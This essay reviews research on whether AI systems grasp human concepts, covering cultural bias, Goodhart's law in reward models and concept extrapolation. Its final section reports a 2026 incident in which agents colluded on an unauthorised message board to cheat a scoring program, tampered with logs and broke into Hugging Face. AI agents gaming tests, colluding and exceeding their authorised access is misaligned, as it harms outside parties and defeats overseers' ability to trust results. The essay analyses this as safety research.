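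*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people, including representative samples of the UK and the US, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree. Developers can use the data to check whether pooling the ratings hides a group's preferences. But all the participants spoke English, so the data can't show how pooling affects the preferences of someone who speaks only Bengali.

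Knowing who the raters are isn't enough if they never see an answer they like. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, argues that existing ways of collecting preferences can't teach a system some of them. For example, if a daughter asked for advice and both answers told her to decide alone, a rater who thought she should call her brothers first could only choose between those answers. The rater might pick the better-written one, but that choice wouldn't reveal the preference for calling the brothers. Collecting more ratings of similar answers wouldn't reveal it either. The paper aims for systems that can represent a wider range of preferences, but it doesn't recommend that they satisfy every one.

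These are good reasons to think pooling can flatten differences, but it doesn't explain the whole lean. Durmus and colleagues varied how much training on human feedback their model received and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. Tao and colleagues also found a strong lean towards self-expression in GPT-3, which, unlike GPT-3.5, was not trained on human feedback. The text models first learn from is probably an important cause too, since much of it is in English.

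### Shampoo, uncles and polite refusals

Atari and colleagues gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in Western countries more often choose hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Everyone in the study presumably knew what shampoo is for, so the difference is in which relationship comes to mind first. Odd-one-out tests depend on the same kind of judgement, so how closely a model matches human similarity judgements may depend on where the people being compared live.

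Kinship terms allow a more precise test. Hindi has one word for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and another for his younger brother (*chacha*), while English calls both "uncle". Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked models to write relatives birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts were in English and specified the exact relationship. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used a correct term in 36% of its messages, but chose the right one from four options 91% of the time.

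The multiple-choice test was fairly easy, because the wrong options weren't chosen to be closely related to the right one. Pardasani and Singh also warn that the difference doesn't prove the model knows the terms, since writing a message also requires spelling and script. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B never used the Korean alphabet in its 162 Korean messages. But some mistakes concern the relationship itself. GPT-OSS-120B addressed a Hindi speaker's maternal grandmother with the word for a paternal one. The best model, GLM-5.1, used a correct term 72% of the time, so a language model can do the task most of the time.

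Kinship terms are also a favourable case because they are easy to define. *Tau* means "father's elder brother", and any system that has the concepts of father, brother and age can combine them. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) describes adding *pāan'i*, a kinship term that a model had probably never encountered, by translating its definition into a short program.

A model may understand a foreign term from its definition and still handle it less well than a familiar one. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave models 500 pairs of kinship problems that were identical except that one version used ordinary words and the other used invented words with definitions. The models did better with ordinary words, by 35.6 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and 5.4 for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. Changing the wording or how much the models could reason before answering reduced the difference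 considerably.

Politeness is harder to define in this way. In *taarof*, a Persian form of ritual courtesy, a taxi driver may say there is no need to pay, and the passenger is expected to insist. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests models on 450 such situations and finds that they do worse than native speakers. A system that took the driver at his word would misunderstand what counts as an offer. In a hospital, it might treat a patient's "please don't go to any trouble" as a refusal of treatment. That would be an error about what consent is, which a survey of the system's opinions about consent wouldn't reveal.

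None of these studies tests how well models understand family decisions about an unconscious patient. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas come closest, but they measure what a model recommends. A better test would describe several families, ask the model whose agreement each family would consider necessary, and compare its answers with those of people from each family's community.

### What would show that a concept is out of reach

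A low score on *taarof* could just mean that a model has seen too few examples. To show that the model cannot learn the concept, researchers would have to teach it properly and find that the model still fails. They could give the model an explanation in Persian and in English, then thousands of new situations with corrections from native speakers. For comparison, they would teach it an equally complicated custom from a well-documented culture, starting from the same level of knowledge.

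Suppose native speakers agree on 90% of new cases. If the model reached 70% after 100 examples and 75% after both 1,000 and 10,000, while it reached 90% on the other custom, more examples of the same kind would be unlikely to help. The evidence for this would be stronger if larger models stopped at the same level, and if they failed both when choosing a response and when writing one. The researchers should also teach adults who grew up elsewhere. If these adults learned from the same lessons to recognise a polite refusal and the models didn't, the models would be lacking something that people from different cultures share. If the adults also stopped at 75%, the lessons might be inadequate, or the concept might require years of life among people who use it.

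None of these studies ran such a test, but their results mostly suggest under-representation. Models do better when someone names the country or describes the custom, and newer or larger models often do better on the same task. The hardest cases may be customs that people seldom write about because everyone around them already knows them. Researchers would have to collect examples of these customs from the community before they could tell whether a model was unable to learn the concept or had not been trained on examples of it.

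## How close is close enough

A model that agreed with native speakers on 90% of polite refusals would still misread one in ten. In conversation this would do little harm. If a passenger took a taxi driver's polite refusal of payment literally, the driver would look surprised and the passenger would again offer to pay. The mistakes would also occur only as often as the refusals the model misreads happened to come up.

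Mistakes matter more when a system searches through many possible actions and takes the one that scores best on its own version of a concept, because it will tend to choose actions it overrates. The stroke patient's daughter would have the same problem if she chose a nursing home by comparing brochures. The more brochures she read, the more likely she would be to choose a home whose brochure made it look better than it was.

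### Choosing the best-looking of a thousand plans

Suppose the hospital's system compares 1,000 care plans for her mother. Their true values to her follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system's estimates correlate with them at 0.9. That is much more accurate than the digital twins, whose answers correlated at about 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

On average, the best of 1,000 plans is 3.24 standard deviations better than a typical plan. If the system's errors also follow a bell curve, the plan it chooses will average 0.9 × 3.24, or about 2.9, standard deviations better. Its mistakes lose the patient a tenth of the improvement a perfect judge would have gained for her, however many plans it compares.

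The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Wealth, unlike height, has a heavy tail, since some people are a thousand times richer than average. The last column below uses heavy-tailed errors (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), scaled so that the correlation is still 0.9.

| Plans compared | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with bell-curve errors | Gain with heavy-tailed errors |
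|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | about 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | about 0.1 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, comparing a thousand times as many plans gives the patient a worse plan, hardly better than one picked at random. Yet a developer who checked only the correlation would think the two systems were equally accurate.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the shape of the error distribution matters. A plan can get a very high score because it is very good, because the system greatly overrates it, or through some mixture of the two. Under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If quality and error both follow bell curves, an extreme value of either is therefore very unlikely, and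 the top-scoring plan is usually both fairly good and somewhat overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous overestimate is more likely than that mixture, so the top-scoring plan is usually an ordinary one that the system has wildly overrated. For example, if the system estimates the patient's wellbeing from complaints in the nurses' notes, it might choose a plan under which staff enter her room too rarely to record any.

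### What the theorems assume

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They write the system's score as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an option and X is the error. They then ask what happens to the average V of options that score at least t, as t grows without limit. If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random. If the tail of X is as light as a bell curve's and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit too.

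Both results assume that the error is independent of the value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Without that assumption, even light-tailed errors can be a problem. In their counterexample, the system judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large errors about ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then all go to ordinary plans, so the patient can never gain more than one standard deviation, however hard the system searches. (They put the eventual gain at zero, but on their figures it approaches one.)

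Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings usually penalise a model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour, partly to limit the damage from errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues prove, this time without assuming independence, that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer one time in a billion, and that answer mistakenly scores ten million points. If the model starts giving it one time in ten million, its average score rises by about one point, though its behaviour has hardly changed. Answers that are rarer and more overrated would raise the average further with an even smaller change.

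Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, programs trained to predict people's ratings, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues found that training a model too hard against such scores makes it worse by the standard the scores are meant to approximate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those scores were not independent of the true value.

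A concept can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Suppose nurses divide 40 hours a week equally among a patient's pain relief, exercise, washing and company, and the benefit of each is the square root of the hours it gets. The total benefit is 4 × √10, or about 12.6. A system whose concept of good care includes only pain relief and exercise would give each 20 hours. The benefit it counts would rise from 6.3 to 8.9, while the patient's total benefit would fall from 12.6 to 8.9.

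Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that such a loss can be unlimited. Under their conditions, a system that keeps pursuing a fixed objective that omits anything a person cares about will eventually push her wellbeing below any given level. The things she cares about must compete for limited resources, and gains in one must eventually stop making up for losses in another. Whatever the objective omits must also be able to get bad enough to bring her wellbeing that low. The nursing example doesn't meet this last condition, because no benefit can fall below zero.

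One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that this model rules out improvements without trade-offs. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to her bed and be better off in every way. The objection is fair if the model is taken as a description of ordinary life, where much of an assistant's work is finding such improvements. But a system that kept optimising would use them up and then have to make trade-offs.

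Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The system could leave everything its objective omits unchanged, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Or people could keep revising the objective as they see the results, adding washing back once the patient is visibly dirty. This works in their model if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react. It also requires a system that lets people make the revisions.

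These theorems, like the limit on the damage from ignoring Alice's construal, concern extremes that a system in ordinary use may never approach. A correlation of 0.9 is good enough for a system that suggests three plans to a doctor. But if a system searches a million plans and carries out the one it rates highest, we can't infer much from the correlation without knowing something about the system's worst errors.

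### Cases that nobody can check

The largest errors are likely in cases unlike any the system has learned from. The commenter who doubted that engineers could point a system at a person gave an extreme version of this worry, using Wentworth's particle simulator. The simulator might learn to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where its supervisor usually stands, rather than whether a human would accept something. After she goes home, those sound waves no longer convey her judgment, but the simulator will still compute a result and act on it.

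The commenter argued that testing on held-back data wouldn't reveal the problem, because that data also comes from times when the supervisor was there. Developers couldn't collect the missing data later either, since nobody ever judges the cases in question.

Dukakis replied that someone could always be present, although he wasn't sure this was necessary. The commenter found it hard to imagine people checking every answer from a widely used chatbot. Dukakis also thought that a system trained on many unrelated documents would gain little from learning physical clues such as where each one was stored. If the system did rely on such clues, he thought, it would make fairly obvious mistakes on new material, and its developer would lose money until the developer fixed them. He added that the worry was about systems with almost complete knowledge of the physical world. He thought such a system might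 use familiar concepts, and that even if its concepts were alien, it might not have the problem.

His point about money is convincing for mistakes that customers can see. It is much weaker for the stroke patient, because unless she recovers, nobody will find out whether she would have accepted the plan. Having a supervisor doesn't help much either, because the daughter can report only her own reaction.

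Sometimes even people can't tell how a concept applies in a new situation. Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, uses "concept extrapolation" to mean the skill of safely extending a concept from the narrow situations in which someone learned it to much broader ones. He thinks people have this skill to some degree and that an aligned AI system would need more of it. A concept may stop making sense when the features that defined it no longer occur together, or when a system adopts a new model of the world.

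The ventilator made it unclear what counted as death. Before doctors had ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working would stop breathing, and her heart would stop within minutes, so nobody needed to know which of these events was death. Once a machine could keep the heart beating for days after the brain had stopped, doctors and lawmakers had to choose. Many countries now count such a patient as dead, but some families and religious groups still disagree. An AI system that had learned "dead" perfectly from older records could have classified such a patient as dead or alive. People could reasonably have asked it to notice that the old signs of death no longer occurred together, and to say so before acting.

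### Judgements that people can get wrong

Even when people are there to judge, they can be wrong. In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao points out that people use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and that a good enough fake will fool them. Because people will call the fake a tree, a system can predict them better by learning their procedure, mistakes included, than by learning what is "actually" a tree, meaning roughly what people would conclude after studying enough biology. Gao adds that further study might never lead people to a single answer.

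If engineers then tell the system to produce as many trees as possible, and it uses the concept that predicts people's reactions, it may fill a park with papier-mâché trees. Asking for "actual trees" doesn't help, because the system still has to interpret the word "actual". The same could happen with consent. A patient who signs a form she can't read will seem to most observers to have consented. A system that searched for plans observers would call consensual could end up favouring long forms that patients sign without understanding them.

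This conflicts with Bushnaq's suggestion that a good predictor would also represent what people would want after further thought. Both could be right, since a system might represent the considered judgement for some purposes and use the quick one to predict ratings. Gao hopes that some concepts are universal enough for the system's best model of the world to contain something close to "actually a tree". Training would then connect the human word to that concept more easily than to a detailed imitation of human error. But he expects the system's model to move further from human concepts as the system becomes more capable.

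One reader asked whether the imperfect human procedure might be good enough for a system that doesn't optimise very hard and is meant only to be honest, accept correction and help build its successor. Gao appears to have replied that this seemed plausible, because his argument was about systems far more capable than people.

### Avoiding borderline cases, or asking about them

Some people think that fuzzy edges matter little because a system can avoid them. A doctor who isn't sure whether a nod counts as consent can ask again or find an interpreter. The stroke patient's daughter could likewise tell the system to act alone only when every reasonable interpretation of "what she would want" gives the same answer, and to ask her otherwise.

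A LessWrong commenter suspects the opposite, that most of the risk lies at the edges of concepts. Two systems that learn from slightly different examples will agree about the middle of a concept but draw its boundary in slightly different places, and developers can't easily learn or test the cases between the two boundaries. The commenter also has a vague intuition that a concept with many features has a large boundary. Misunderstandings between people often arise at the boundaries of concepts too.

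Asking people about borderline cases seems a good policy for most everyday decisions. If a system makes 200 small decisions a day and 5% of them are borderline, it has to ask ten questions, which a family might put up with. People's own concepts are imprecise, which is another reason to tolerate disagreement about those ten. But the policy depends on the system recognising borderline cases, and before extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision models were poor at judging which broad comparisons people found hard. If a patient says yes because her son is standing behind her, a system that has never met a similar case may mistake hers for a clear one.

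Avoidance also requires a safe alternative. With the ventilator there may not be one, because leaving it on and turning it off could both be borderline, and waiting means leaving it on. The system can then only ask the daughter, who may be no surer than it is.

### Using a concept as a limit or as a goal

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how accurately an AI system must grasp a human concept depends on what it uses the concept for. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or escape human control. Such a system needs human concepts mainly to recognise which actions to reject.

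He compares recognising a photograph of a cat with producing the most cat-like image possible. Programs that recognise cats make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they work well on most new photographs. A program that searched for the image it rates as most cat-like would select for exactly those mistakes. Carlsmith similarly imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second system isn't necessarily dangerous. Two honest people also disagree about far-fetched cases, and we don't conclude that one of them will lie to us in the next unusual situation.

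A hypothetical example shows both the strength of this argument and its limit. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible business plans, 500 of them honest, and it mistakes ten of the dishonest plans for honest ones. It then picks the most profitable of the 510 plans it considers honest. If honesty is unrelated to profit, the chance that it picks a dishonest plan is 10 in 510, or about 2%. If every dishonest plan is more profitable than every honest one, it is certain to pick a dishonest plan. The system's concept of honesty is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, seeking profit leads it to choose one of the ten plans it misjudged.

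Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A system determined to achieve something, but taught not to lie, may find another harmful route that doesn't count as lying. He points out that the problem would remain even if the system had exactly the human concept of honesty, since people also find technically honest ways to mislead. He hopes developers can reduce it by leaving few dangerous routes open. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a limit. If it is too weak, the system will override it when the stakes are high, and if it is too strong, the system may become too cautious to be useful.

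He says that alien concepts make a system harder to predict, and that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems with strange motives to refuse power. But he claims nobody has shown that a slightly wrong idea of which actions to reject leads to disaster in the way that a slightly wrong long-term goal might. This seems right for a system that advises the daughter. It is less reassuring for a system whose goal is to make her mother's life go as well as possible, because that system would maximise "what she would want".

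### Knowing what people want and acting on it

All of this assumes that the system acts on its concepts. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and would do so when asked in plain English. He thought writers at MIRI had treated specifying human values as a large part of the alignment problem. He argued that if GPT-4 had made that part much easier, they should be more optimistic.

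Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected a highly capable system to be ignorant of what people value. They thought the hard part was getting the system to care. Bensinger had made the same point ten years earlier in an essay about a genie that knows what its master means but doesn't care. Another writer on LessWrong gives an everyday example. He knows his neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour can't make him want to give it.

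GPT-4's grasp of what people value is useful in practice, because GPT-4 can check another system's plans. But Barnett's evidence comes from the kinds of cases people think to ask about. It gives little indication of how reliable GPT-4's judgement would be if another system searched a million plans for the one GPT-4 rated highest.

In his 2024 comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky guessed that his disagreement with Wentworth came more from his doubts about steering a system than from his doubts about its concepts. Wentworth replied that they didn't differ on steering, since he didn't expect ordinary training to steer a system reliably either. So they can disagree sharply about whether machines will share human concepts and still both expect today's training methods to fail.

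Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because current systems often behave well in situations their training didn't cover. He complains that some people treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. When he wrote, he knew of no worrying case in which a system had gone rogue to pursue a strange, inhuman goal. The systems that misbehaved mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task or serve some other purpose that people could easily understand.

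### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

We can apply the distinction between lacking a concept and disregarding it to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

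According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days on getting the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

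If the agents had believed that cheating was allowed, they would have had less reason to hide it, so their efforts to deceive the scoring program suggest that they had a fairly accurate idea of what it was supposed to reject. There is also direct evidence that at least one of them had the relevant concept. A reader on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation* quotes a passage about an agent that worked out what another agent was probably doing, called it malicious, and decided not to take part.

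Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. A poker player hides her cards without thinking she is breaking a rule, and an agent might hide a cheat just because hiding it raises its score. The agents were assigned to hack, so some may have regarded fooling the scoring program as part of the exercise. One agent's refusal also doesn't show what hundreds of others were thinking. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. That would explain why they cheated, but it doesn't settle whether they knew people would object.

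The break-in is harder to explain as a misunderstanding than the cheating is. Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and a system that can plan such an attack has almost certainly learned from a lot of text in which people call unauthorised access a crime. On balance, the evidence suggests that at least some of the agents disregarded what people wanted rather than misunderstood it. This also fits the pattern Carlsmith described, since getting a high score on a test is a goal any student would recognise.

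Many agents may never have asked themselves whether their actions were allowed, which would fall between misunderstanding and disregard. Miao and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale, when models that could identify a user's country still gave temperatures in the wrong units. Investigators could look for this in the agents' written reasoning, although it may leave out some of what influenced them. They could also describe the agents' actions to a fresh copy of the same model, with no task to complete, and ask it whether the people running the test would have allowed those actions.

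If the fresh copy wrongly answered yes, its concept of permission would need correcting. If it answered no, and the agents never mentioned permission in their reasoning, reminding them to consider it might prevent some attacks. If the agents had concluded that people would forbid the attack and gone ahead anyway, a more accurate concept of permission would not have stopped them.
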